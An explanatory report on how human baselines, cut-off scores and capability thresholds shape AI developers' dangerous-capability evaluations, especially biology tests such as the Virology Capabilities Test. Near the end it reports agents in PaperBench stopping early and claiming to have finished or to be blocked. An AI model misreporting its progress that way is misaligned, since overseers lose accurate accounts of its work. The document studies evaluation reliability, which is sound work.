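# Human baselines and thresholds in AI capability evaluations: why they are fragile and how they affect safety conclusions

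## What human baselines and cut-offs do in a dangerous-capability evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into an electricity company's network. AI developers run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, and government institutes and specialist firms run them as well. The results influence who may use the model, which requests the developer blocks, and how well the developer protects the model from theft.

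Much of this testing compares models with people. Evaluators give the same test to a defined group, such as virologists with doctorates, and that group's measured performance is the human baseline. Someone who takes the test for this purpose is called a baseliner. Evaluators also choose a pass mark for the model, often derived from the baseline.

The practice was voluntary at first. Around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the leading developers committed to naming the levels of risk they would treat as intolerable. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that new laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, increasingly require developers to have written safety policies of this kind.

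### From a feared harm to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how, and what stops them now. Whether an ability is dangerous depends on those things. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can explain uranium enrichment without bringing anyone who lacks centrifuges closer to a bomb. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through a cyber case in which the attacker is a software developer employed at a power plant or similar site. General programming skill and the ability to scout the target from outside are not a concern here, because this attacker can already program and already works at the site. The ability worth testing is moving from machine to machine inside the network without setting off alarms.

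In a hypothetical case, a developer fears that someone with an undergraduate science degree could use its model to grow a dangerous virus. The developer's biologists say that written methods exist, but that experiments often fail and a beginner cannot work out why the cells died or nothing grew. Troubleshooting is the obstacle, so a model that troubleshoots well would remove it.

The developer's safety policy then sets a capability threshold, which is the level of ability, described in words, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The invented policy sets it at a model that gives beginners troubleshooting help they would otherwise need from an expert. Real policies are similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological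 weapons of catastrophic potential. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found slight variations on this idea in six companies' policies as of May 2025.

Policies describe harm in words because it mostly can't be quantified. One way to estimate it is to multiply the number of attempted attacks per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success, then compare the totals with and without AI. Anterola and colleagues tried this. They built a working model for cyberattacks, but had to set many of its parameters using their own judgement. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to support any figure.

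Evaluators can't run the real task, which would mean asking a beginner to grow a dangerous virus, so they build a substitute test. The test in this invented example has 50 short-answer questions. Each describes a failed virology experiment and asks for the cause.

A proxy task can differ considerably from the ability it is meant to measure. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that finding errors planted in a published protocol does not show that a model can help a user whose own experiment has failed. Uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with a control group who do not, show a similar gap between writing a protocol and doing laboratory work. CSIS reports one in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial with 153 participants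 in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task.

The model takes the test and gets 15 of the 50 questions right, a score of 30%. That score depends partly on elicitation, the evaluators' effort to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, cites earlier work in which single techniques of this kind raised test performance enough to rival significantly larger models.

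Ten practising virologists answer the same 50 questions. They score 22, 28, 32, 36, 38, 42, 44, 48, 52 and 58%. Their average score, 40%, is the human baseline.

Before testing the model, the evaluators decided that a model scoring below the experts' average does not offer expert troubleshooting help. The experts averaged 40%, so that is the cut-off, the score on one test that evaluators take as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The model scores 30%, so the evaluators conclude that it has not reached the threshold, and the developer releases it with its ordinary safeguards.

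If the score had been 45%, the decision would have been different. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the "if-then" structure of such policies, in which crossing a threshold triggers stronger safety and security measures. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it.

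### Why a raw score has no meaning for safety

The model's 30% is hard to interpret without the ten experts' scores. If the questions had been multiple choice with four options, random guessing would have earned about 25%, and the model would have shown almost no ability. If the virologists had averaged 15%, the same 30% would have been twice the expert score and a reason for concern. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a 60% score, which they say nobody can translate into real-world risk without a comparison.

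Published reports sometimes leave out the human comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared what three developers disclosed about testing their models on versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals, which the other two reports lacked, but omitted the human scores. Readers could see how precise the model's score was, but they could not tell from the report alone how it compared with human performance.

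A group average is one of several human reference points. Another is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. At that probability, a model with a two-hour horizon would be expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Uplift trials use people as a control group. Any fixed test eventually saturates, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them, and comparing their scores with the experts' 40% then adds little. This is already a problem in biology and chemistry, where the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025, according to CSIS, that leading models had passed expert baselines on a variety of tests.

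### The words in the policy and the number on the test

Writers often use "threshold" for both the capability threshold in a policy and the cut-off score on a test, which hides the need to argue that the score corresponds to the policy's wording. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) make this argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with the claim that a model cannot raise a person without technical expertise to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. They replace it with a claim that evaluators can check, that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on a set of puzzles about finding software flaws. The replacement is sound only if the puzzles predict real attacks and the scores separate the tiers of attacker. To tell whether the scores separate the tiers, evaluators need to know how both the non-expert and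 the apprentice would do with only internet search.

In practice the step is often imprecise. Every biological threshold that the Frontier Model Forum examined depends on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes in its brief that developers must judge for themselves what that word means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised an earlier version of Anthropic's policy because most of its thresholds had no number and the one that did had no method of measurement. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

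That flexibility is reasonable because tests go out of date faster than policies do, but it can lead to disputes over whether a model has crossed a threshold. Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to settle thresholds at the design stage, in terms clear enough for experts to agree on whether a result exceeds them, because a dispute during the final assessment does far more damage. Differences in wording can also lead to different verdicts on the same model. In the 2025 policies that Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold concerned what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerned additional expected harm at severe scale, so a model could meet OpenAI's threshold without yet meeting Google DeepMind's.

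Cut-offs also differ in the conclusions they support. Evaluators conclude that a model lacks a capability if it scores below a rule-out cut-off, and that it has the capability if it scores above a rule-in cut-off. Ruling out a capability requires a test easier than the real task, because a model that fails such a test is unlikely to manage the real task. Passing an easy test is only weak evidence of the capability, so ruling it in requires a test about as demanding as the real task.

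McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice troubleshooting test. If a model scores below 60%, that is strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill, because choosing among printed answers is much easier than helping at a laboratory bench. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the evaluators must test further.

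The invented 40% is also a rule-out cut-off. The developer has set no rule-in cut-off on this test, because even 90% on written questions would not prove that a beginner could turn the model's advice into a growing virus. If the model scored 40% or more, the evaluators could not rule the capability out and would move on to a more realistic test, perhaps an uplift trial with a harmless virus.

Some developers also want warning before a model reaches the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a safety buffer, measured in computing power or months, and a test result that indicates the model is still that far from the threshold. A cut-off with a buffer is lower than one meant to mark the threshold itself.

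### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluation can wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe (false reassurance) or that a safe model may be dangerous (false alarm). False reassurance can lead to the public release of a model that helps people build weapons. False alarms also do harm because, as Gekker and colleagues note, over-strict evaluations hold back useful models and can erode trust in the tests before a real danger appears.

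A human baseline that is too low exaggerates the model's ability and can cause a false alarm. Suppose the evaluators had given the ten virologists one hour for all 50 questions, no reference works, and a flat fee regardless of their score, and their average had dropped to 28%. The cut-off would have dropped with it, putting the model's 30% above the line. The finding would have changed from "lacks the capability" to "cannot rule it out", even though the model's ability was the same.

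A fault in how the model is tested has the opposite effect. Suppose the experts again have their proper time and average 40%, but the evaluators ran the model only once, without web search, and marked its refusals to answer as wrong. With search, better prompts and a way round the refusals, the same model scores 44%. The original test, with its score of 30%, missed an ability that a determined user could have brought out, and the decision to release the model with ordinary safeguards was based on a falsely reassuring result.

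If both faults occur together, the evaluators compare the under-tested model's 30% with the rushed experts' 28% and report that they cannot rule the capability out. A careful comparison of 44% with 40% would have led to the same conclusion, but the evaluators reached it by luck, and the same procedure could give the wrong answer for the next model.

| Link | Fault | Error it makes likelier |
|---|---|---|
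| Threat model | Leaves out an attacker or a route to harm | False reassurance |
| Test | Much easier than the real task | False alarm |
| Test | Made up of tasks that the model happens to do badly | False reassurance |
| Model score | Weak elicitation | False reassurance |
| Human baseline | Too low, because experts were rushed, ill-equipped or unmotivated | False alarm |
| Human baseline | Too high, because experts answered only questions in their own specialism | False reassurance |
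| Cut-off | Too low for the threshold | False alarm |
| Cut-off | Too high for the threshold | False reassurance |

The rows on the human baseline assume that the cut-off moves with the baseline. If a developer instead fixed the cut-off at 40% for other reasons, rushed experts would not affect it, but the developer would have to justify the 40%. Faults can also be deliberate. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure to release a model gives evaluators a reason to choose tasks it performs poorly on.

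Modest faults were enough to reverse the finding because the invented model's score of 30% was close to the experts' 40%. If the model had scored 3%, those faults would have mattered little. Developers used to have such wide margins more often than they do now. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling out that level of capability was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than the company would like.

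On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. This top-level threshold covers, among other things, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI based its judgment on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It did not conclude that Astra had this capability, but the possibility was enough for it to tighten security, monitor every use of the model as an agent, and pause internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls. The announcement contains no test score, human baseline or cut-off, so outsiders cannot check how close the judgment was.

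## Which people the model is compared with

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September 2026, compares Astra with people on four biology tests. It uses 36 virologists on one test, 19 laboratory scientists on another and 12 on a third. On the fourth, it compares Astra's answers with those that a panel of experts most often gave. None of these people were beginners, although the tests are used to assess a threshold that concerns help for beginners.

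### Choosing the group

OpenAI's "High" biological threshold covers models that can meaningfully help "novice" actors create known severe threats. Evaluators could compare a model with novices or with the specialists whose help novices lack.

Comparing a model with novices is mainly useful for ruling a capability out, since a model that scores below them can teach them little. A higher score is only weak evidence of the capability, because a textbook also contains more information than a novice knows.

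Specialists represent the expert adviser a novice cannot find. If a model answers as well as they do, that kind of advice is no longer scarce. If it scores lower, it is not a substitute for an expert, but it could still give a novice meaningful help. In the invented case above, the virologists averaged 40% and the model scored 30%. Suppose that ten science graduates, the people the threat model is about, took the same test and averaged 6%. The model would answer five times as many questions correctly as the average graduate. A developer that rules out danger because its model scores below experts is assuming that only expert-level help matters, and it needs to justify that assumption.

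If the feared user is already an expert, a model that only matches the expert score may add little to what that user knows. OpenAI's "Critical" biological threshold covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. In most of OpenAI's current tests for this level, the model has to predict the results of unpublished experiments. The cut-offs for these tests are based largely on expert judgement rather than on the scores of people who took them.

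A team baseline would support a stronger claim, that a model can replace a group of people with different expertise. None of the four tests for the High threshold has a reported score for a team that worked together. A baseline of ordinary adults supports claims about general ability but is of little use for virology, where nearly all of them would be guessing.

### Choosing the statistic

Once evaluators have chosen a comparison group, they still have to reduce its scores to one number. Suppose ten experts score 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 24, 27, 31, 38 and 45% on a test, and a model scores 30%.

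The ten experts' mean score is 25.2% and their median is 23%. The model beats both, but falls just short of the third-best expert, who scored 31%, and well short of the best, who scored 45%. If the evaluators set the rule-out cut-off at the mean or median, they cannot rule the capability out, but if they set it at the third-best or best expert's score, they conclude that the model lacks it. The same model could truthfully be described as better than most experts in a press release and as below the expert mark in the safety report.

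A novice who asked one of these experts at random could expect the mean score, so a model that scores above the mean is a better source of answers than a randomly chosen specialist. The mean is higher than the median because the two high scorers pull it up. Beating the median shows only that the model outscores at least half the group.

Roughly four-fifths of the group score at or below the 80th percentile, which represents a strong but not exceptional specialist. With ten people, its value depends on how it is calculated. The simplest rule takes the eighth-lowest score, 31%, while a common spreadsheet formula interpolates between the eighth and ninth and gives 32.4%. A model that scored 32% would therefore pass under the first method and fail under the second.

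If a model beats the best human score, that supports the claim that nobody in the sample could have done better. But that score depends on one person, and it tends to rise as more people take the test, even if the profession as a whole is no more knowledgeable.

Demanding that a model beat strong experts is therefore cautious in a rule-in cut-off and careless in a rule-out one.

Evaluators calculate a consensus score by taking the most common expert answer to each question and marking those answers as though one person had given them. This score can be higher than every individual expert's score. If three experts answer three questions and each misses a different one, each scores 67%, but the majority answer is always right, so the consensus score is 100%. The consensus score can also be lower than the best expert's score, because experts who have never tried a procedure may outvote the only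 one who has.

The median expert and the expert consensus can score very differently on the same test. In the system card for its o1 models, OpenAI reported a multiple-choice test on which the expert consensus was 80% and the median expert scored 57%. Every model beat the median but none beat the consensus, so the choice of cut-off would have determined whether all of the models were flagged or none were.

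Decisions about who belongs in the group can have the same effect. If the evaluators in the example excluded the four lowest scorers as too junior to be experts, the mean of the remaining six would be 31.2%, above the model's 30%. This is one reason McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state the experts' specific fields and their education or experience. They point out that "expert" leaves much room for interpretation and may include people whose expertise has little bearing on the threat. They also want developers to disclose recruitment that could skew the sample, such as drawing all the experts from one research group.

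### The Virology Capabilities Test

Several developers' safety reports include the same expert comparison, which comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risk, built the test. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, listed the VCT among the three public benchmarks most common in developers' biological evaluations and judged it substantially more informative than the other two.

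The test covers practical laboratory work: isolating viruses, altering their genes, growing tissue cultures and working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio concentrated on methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, and left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. Ho and Berg say the aim was to write practically relevant questions whose answers people could not find on the internet. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, know-how people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down.

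Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed the questions. SecureBio and the Astra card give the total as 322, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from two months earlier, gives 350. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones, with no partial credit.

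That marking rule lowers scores and widens the differences between them. Four statements can be true or false in 16 combinations and ten statements in 1,024, so blind guessing earns about 6% at best. Suppose, as a simplification, that every question had six statements and that a test-taker judged each one independently. Someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would get about 23% of the questions right, which is close to the experts' average. Someone who judged 91% correctly would get about 57%, which is close to Astra's score. Under these assumptions, a 13-point difference in judging statements becomes a 34-point difference on the test.

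The baseline comes from 36 expert virologists, who had internet access and averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas of expertise. The 78th percentile was 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31%, treats it as an estimate of the 80th percentile, and uses it as its cut-off.

Matching questions to people raises the experts' scores above what they would get on the whole test, since a specialist in one family of viruses skips the questions about others. The average of 22.1% is therefore close to what a novice would get by asking a virologist in the right field each question, which is more help than any single virologist could give. A model that beats this mark has outscored specialists on questions in their own fields. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes this point about Claude. A model just below the mark might still know more virology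 overall than any one of the 36, so a rule-out at that level could be falsely reassuring.

Matching also makes the experts harder to rank against one another, because a person with an easier set of questions looks stronger. SecureBio notes that experts often answer only an assigned subset of a test. This can badly distort a comparison with the best person. On World Class Bio, another SecureBio test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions in their own field. SecureBio still placed the model at the 100th percentile, which was sensible because two answers are too few to measure anyone's ability. But a comparison with the best person needs a rule for how many questions an expert must answer to be included.

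Models had passed the virologists' average by September 2025, when Anthropic reported that Claude had gone from scoring below the experts to comfortably exceeding them within a year. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, higher than any of the human experts. Of the models SecureBio had previously tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had outscored every expert.

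GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 55.5% in OpenAI's test and 53.5% in SecureBio's. OpenAI reported 55.78% for Astra, about two and a half times the expert average. That score rises to 63.11% if the questions Astra refused are counted as correct. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, reported 57.8% for Astra.

On this test, "outperforms experts" can mean that a model scored above the expert mean of 22.1%, above OpenAI's mark of 31%, or above every expert who took the test, which is what SecureBio means by the 100th percentile. A model that scored 25% would meet only the first standard. GPT-5.5 and its successors meet all three, so the choice of statistic no longer changes the finding for them.

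None of the three means that the model is a better virologist. A person wrote each answer key, so the low expert average partly reflects how narrow each expert's experience is, even within a sub-area. It could also reflect keys that other specialists would dispute, though the peer review is meant to prevent this. More importantly, the test-taker only judges written statements about an experiment that someone else has described.

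Sceptics about AI-assisted bioweapons have long argued that the real obstacles are manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, and VCT measures neither. Ho and Berg call a good score on such benchmarks highly ambiguous, but they still thought that beating experts on VCT lent special credibility to the worry about amateurs, because the test is hard and is meant to measure tacit knowledge. That seems fair, because the result removes one reason for confidence, that models don't know what virologists know, but doesn't affect the others.

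### OpenAI's troubleshooting tests

VCT is one of four tests that OpenAI uses for its High biological threshold. All four concern laboratory troubleshooting or tacit knowledge, because OpenAI hypothesizes that these are among the main obstacles for a novice. The Astra card calls the cut-offs "indicative thresholds".

| Test | People | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
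| VCT | 36 virologists | 31% (about the 80th percentile) | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Experts, number not given | 80% (consensus) | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.44% | 63.46% |

ProtocolQA is the only test on which Astra stayed below the mark. Each of its 108 questions contains a common published protocol with a serious error inserted and a description of the bad result, and the test-taker must say how to fix the procedure. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote them as multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI made them harder by requiring short written answers. The 19 scientists in the comparison group each had more than a year of laboratory experience. Astra's score is about 13 points below the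 group's 80th percentile, which doesn't show whether it would beat the average member.

A score below the human baseline here is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Ho and Berg doubt that the inserted errors resemble real ones, and they add that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench to be more realistic. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used, and had to change several steps significantly in any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each protocol, 156 in all, about subtle or realistic mistakes, such as poor technique for homogenising a sample. Twelve other scientists supplied the baseline. The 80th percentile among twelve people is roughly the third-best score, so a couple of individuals largely determine the cut-off.

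The similar human scores of 31% and 36.4% may come from different kinds of experts. The virologists answered questions in their own sub-areas. OpenAI does not say whether the twelve scientists did too, or whether a protein engineer, for example, also had to troubleshoot virology. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose this, along with any other difference between the tests given to people and to the model.

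The 80% consensus score is from the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI built the test's 60 multiple-choice questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Some are deliberately obscure to anyone who has not tried the protocol in question. On those questions, a majority of experts could outvote the one who knows the answer, so the consensus score reflects what the panel shared more than what its most experienced members could do.

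Whether Astra reaches the consensus mark of 80% on this test depends on what one assumes about its refusals. Its scores correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, or 54 if every refusal or evasive answer counts as correct. It needed ten of those 16 disputed questions to reach the mark. It answered 86% of the other 44 correctly, and would have passed if it knew the 16 about as well. The matching figure of 80% suggests that the consensus mark is the one OpenAI used in the o1 card. If so, the median expert scored 57%, and Astra's unadjusted 63% would have passed a cut-off at the median however its refusals were counted.

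OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the mark and, as a precaution, treats Astra as High. That decision does not depend on the tacit-knowledge result. On VCT the model scores so far above the whole group that any of the usual statistics would lead to the same conclusion, and on TroubleshootingBench it exceeds the 80th percentile without any adjustment. The choice of statistic mattered more when models were weaker, and it will matter more again on any new test that models are only beginning to do well on.

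### Two proposals for a steadier reference

Each of these baselines comes from one small panel taking one test. When the test goes out of use, its baseline does too, and nobody can say how scoring above 19 scientists on one test relates to scoring above 12 on another. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed comparing models with a much broader population.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with people across ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. The comparison is meant to measure progress towards general intelligence, not danger. A large sample of people would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly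 a high-school diploma. The researchers chose this group because many real tasks need abilities that formal education develops.

For each faculty, the evaluators would then calculate the share of the sample that the system outperforms. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each. The highest level they describe is the 99th percentile on every faculty. They considered the stronger test of requiring the system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

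A representative sample would end the argument about who counts as an expert and make "human level" mean the same thing across tests. It still involves a choice about whom to include, since it leaves out adults with less schooling. Burnell and colleagues also concede that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

For dangerous capabilities, the larger difficulty is that the tests are too specialised for a general sample of people. If a thousand ordinary adults took VCT, nearly all would score close to zero. A model scoring 15% and a model scoring 56% would both be above the 99th percentile, although the first is below the average virologist and the second is above all the virologists. A general sample could still help in measuring broad abilities that many kinds of misuse need, such as planning or persuading people. Even for these abilities,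 Burnell and colleagues do not regard such tests as a substitute for testing a system in the setting where people will use it.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that most human baselines come from people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers, and who are mostly Western and well educated. They want to rate each question's difficulty by the share of the world's population that could answer it. A model's ability would then be a level on that scale, which would outlast any particular test.

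Nobody can test a random sample of humanity, so they estimate. They start with questions from public tests whose human success rates are known, including school assessments and reasoning puzzles. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. They then describe the people who took the test to a language model, give it their success rate, and ask what the rate would be for the world population, allowing for age, schooling, language and other differences. The estimated share, *p*, becomes a difficulty level:

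*L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*)

With a base *B* of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and so on.

To check the estimates, the researchers gave language models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 if the whole sample was assumed to do as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. The adjustment therefore appears to have made the ranking of questions worse on TIMSS, the more varied and international of the two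 tests.

That is a serious problem for a method meant to estimate figures for the whole world. The check is also easier than the real task, because each subgroup is part of the sample it is used to predict, whereas no one has the true figures for humanity. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the language models have a Western bias and that errors grow with cultural distance.

The steps on the scales are also uneven so far. When the researchers fitted the base separately for each ability, one step in the volume of material to process divided the success rate by about 32. A step in knowledge divided it by about 5, and a step in comprehension hardly changed it. Level 4 in one ability therefore can't be compared with level 4 in another until someone corrects the scales.

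If the estimates could be trusted, the scale would be useful in safety work because it measures how scarce an ability is. A model that reliably answers level 5 questions gives all its users knowledge that only one person in 100,000 has. But an expert virology question is far outside the range of school tests and reasoning puzzles. If 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people could answer it, it belongs at level 5, and if only 8,000 could, at level 6. Deciding between them would require counting and testing virologists, which the scale was meant to make unnecessary. An ability can also be scarce without being dangerous, such as reading Linear B, the script of Mycenaean Greece.

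## The conditions under which people and models are tested

The 36 virologists who set the VCT baseline averaged 22.1% with internet access. Without it, they would probably have scored lower, and models would have passed them sooner. McCaslin and colleagues extend the idea of elicitation to people, since evaluators have to draw out their best work too.

### Conditions that move a human score

Rushing the experts lowered the baseline in the invented case, but the time people actually use also matters. If a panel has eight hours and leaves after two, its score reflects only two hours of work, so McCaslin and colleagues want reports to give both figures. Experts can also have too much time. An expert who spends a week on each question sets a mark that no adviser would reach in a conversation with a novice. A model could fall short of that mark and still be as useful as a real adviser, so its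 low score would be falsely reassuring.

Similarly, experts score too low without the internet access and specialist software they use every day, and too high with tools that no real adviser would have.

Weak incentives lower the human baseline because pay affects how hard people try. A flat fee rewards finishing early and an hourly rate rewards staying, but only a bonus tied to the score rewards correct answers. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of good practice in which experts earn $200 an hour, plus $50, $100 or $200 for scoring above 60, 70 or 80%. The top bonus adds an eighth to the pay of someone who works all eight hours. On a test as hard as VCT, none of those bonuses would be within reach, so they would give the experts little reason to try harder.

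The instructions people receive can also affect their scores. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the independent evaluator METR reports telling people to reach a threshold score on one set of tasks and to score as high as they could in eight hours on another. People who are given a threshold have a reason to stop once they reach it, so evaluators who compared their scores with those of a model that kept improving its answer would underrate the people.

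An awkward interface can also lower people's scores, and many tests come in a format designed for models. Lack of practice lowers scores too. VCT gives no partial credit, so a virologist unfamiliar with that rule may select a doubtful statement and lose all credit for the question. Evaluators often try prompts on sample questions and revise them, which amounts to practice for the model. Giving the experts a few sample questions would offset this advantage, but letting them practice on the test's own questions would push the baseline too high.

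Participants who drop out can bias the human baseline in either direction. Suppose the three weakest virologists in the invented case, who would have scored 22, 28 and 32%, give up halfway and the evaluators discard their answers. The other seven average 45.4%, compared with 40% for the full group, so the model that scored 44% with good elicitation would fall below the baseline instead of above it. If the evaluators instead kept the three and marked their unanswered questions wrong, the baseline would fall below 40%.

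Some studies deliberately keep only the strongest human participants partway through. *PaperBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch, and compared them with people on four of the papers. Three people attempted each paper, but only the best continued after a week, so the later human scores come from the strongest performer on each paper.

Evaluators sometimes save money by giving people only part of a test. Suppose the experts in the invented case would correctly answer 50% of the 30 easier questions and 25% of the 20 harder ones, or 40% overall. The human baseline would be 50% if they took only the easier part and 25% if they took only the harder part. The model's 30% on the full test is well below the first baseline but above the second. Scoring the model on the same questions as the people removes this bias.

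Participants who secretly use AI usually raise the human baseline, because models now outscore experts on many of these tests. Suppose 36 virologists took VCT today and six of them copied answers from a model that scores 55%. If the other 30 averaged 22.1%, the group's mean would rise to 27.6%. The 80th percentile, which OpenAI uses, would rise to about the second-best score among the honest participants, because the six who cheated would take the top six places. A new model that scored below this raised baseline could look safer than it is. Bonuses for high scores make this cheating more tempting.

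*PaperBench* openly allowed its participants to use AI assistants. Such a rule also raises the human score, but readers at least know that the score measures an expert working with an assistant.

### Conditions that move a model's score

Weak elicitation can hide a large part of a model's ability. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an AI agent writes tasks for another model and is scored partly on whether those tasks are suitably hard. Moonshot AI's kimi-k3 averaged 0.184 with a 45-minute limit and 0.541 with a 180-minute limit. The category with the lowest score at 45 minutes, 0.06, improved the most. The extra time let the agent test its drafts on the other model and adjust their difficulty, which it could not do by reasoning alone. The two sets of runs differed in some other respects, so time may not explain the whole gain. Still, anyone who saw only the 45-minute result would have thought the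 agent was bad at this work.

The software that runs a model as an agent, or scaffold, can reverse the ranking of two models. With the standard scaffold in *PaperBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most of the models, including o1, often stopped well before the 12-hour limit, reporting that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. The researchers then removed the option to stop and prompted the models to work in small steps, which raised o1's score to 24.4% and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 16.1%. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would have underrated one of the two models.

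Extra attempts help most when somebody can tell a good attempt from a bad one. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83%

An attacker trying to break into a computer can run all of a model's five attempts and keep whichever works, but a novice given five explanations for a failed cell culture would have to test each one at the bench. If evaluators used the answer key to pick the best of the five explanations, they would credit the model with a choice the novice cannot make, which could cause a false alarm.

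The gain may also be much smaller. A model that always solves the same 15 of 50 questions and never the other 35 still averages 30%, but gains nothing from more attempts. The 83% is the most that five independent attempts could yield when a model averages 30%.

Safety refusals can lower a model's score without lowering its ability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same Anthropic model with different safeguards. The trade publication R&D World reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, while Mythos 5 scored 88.0. Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials. Some of those trials must still have succeeded, because the score could not have exceeded 79.1 if they had all failed.

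Models refuse more often on biology tests, where refusals can decide the result, as they did for Astra on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test. But SecureBio saw no refusals when it ran the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on VCT at least ten times.

One remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did this for some of its biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in 2026, but the helpful-only version was based on an earlier version of the model and still occasionally refused or underperformed. Removing safeguards can also weaken a model. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests on which o1 scored better with its safeguards than without them, and recommend testing both versions.

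### Identical conditions or each side at its best

Evaluators can make a comparison fair in two ways. They can give people and the model the same questions, instructions, time and tools, as Burnell and colleagues propose. Or they can give each side whatever helps it perform best. Under the second approach, the experts get a readable interface, breaks and a bonus, and the model gets carefully developed prompts and a large computing budget.

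Identical conditions suit a claim about relative ability, such as that a model writes better software than a professional when both have two hours and no internet access. Under these conditions, a difference in resources cannot explain the result. However, "identical" is hard to define, because a model and a person do very different amounts of work in an hour or for a dollar.

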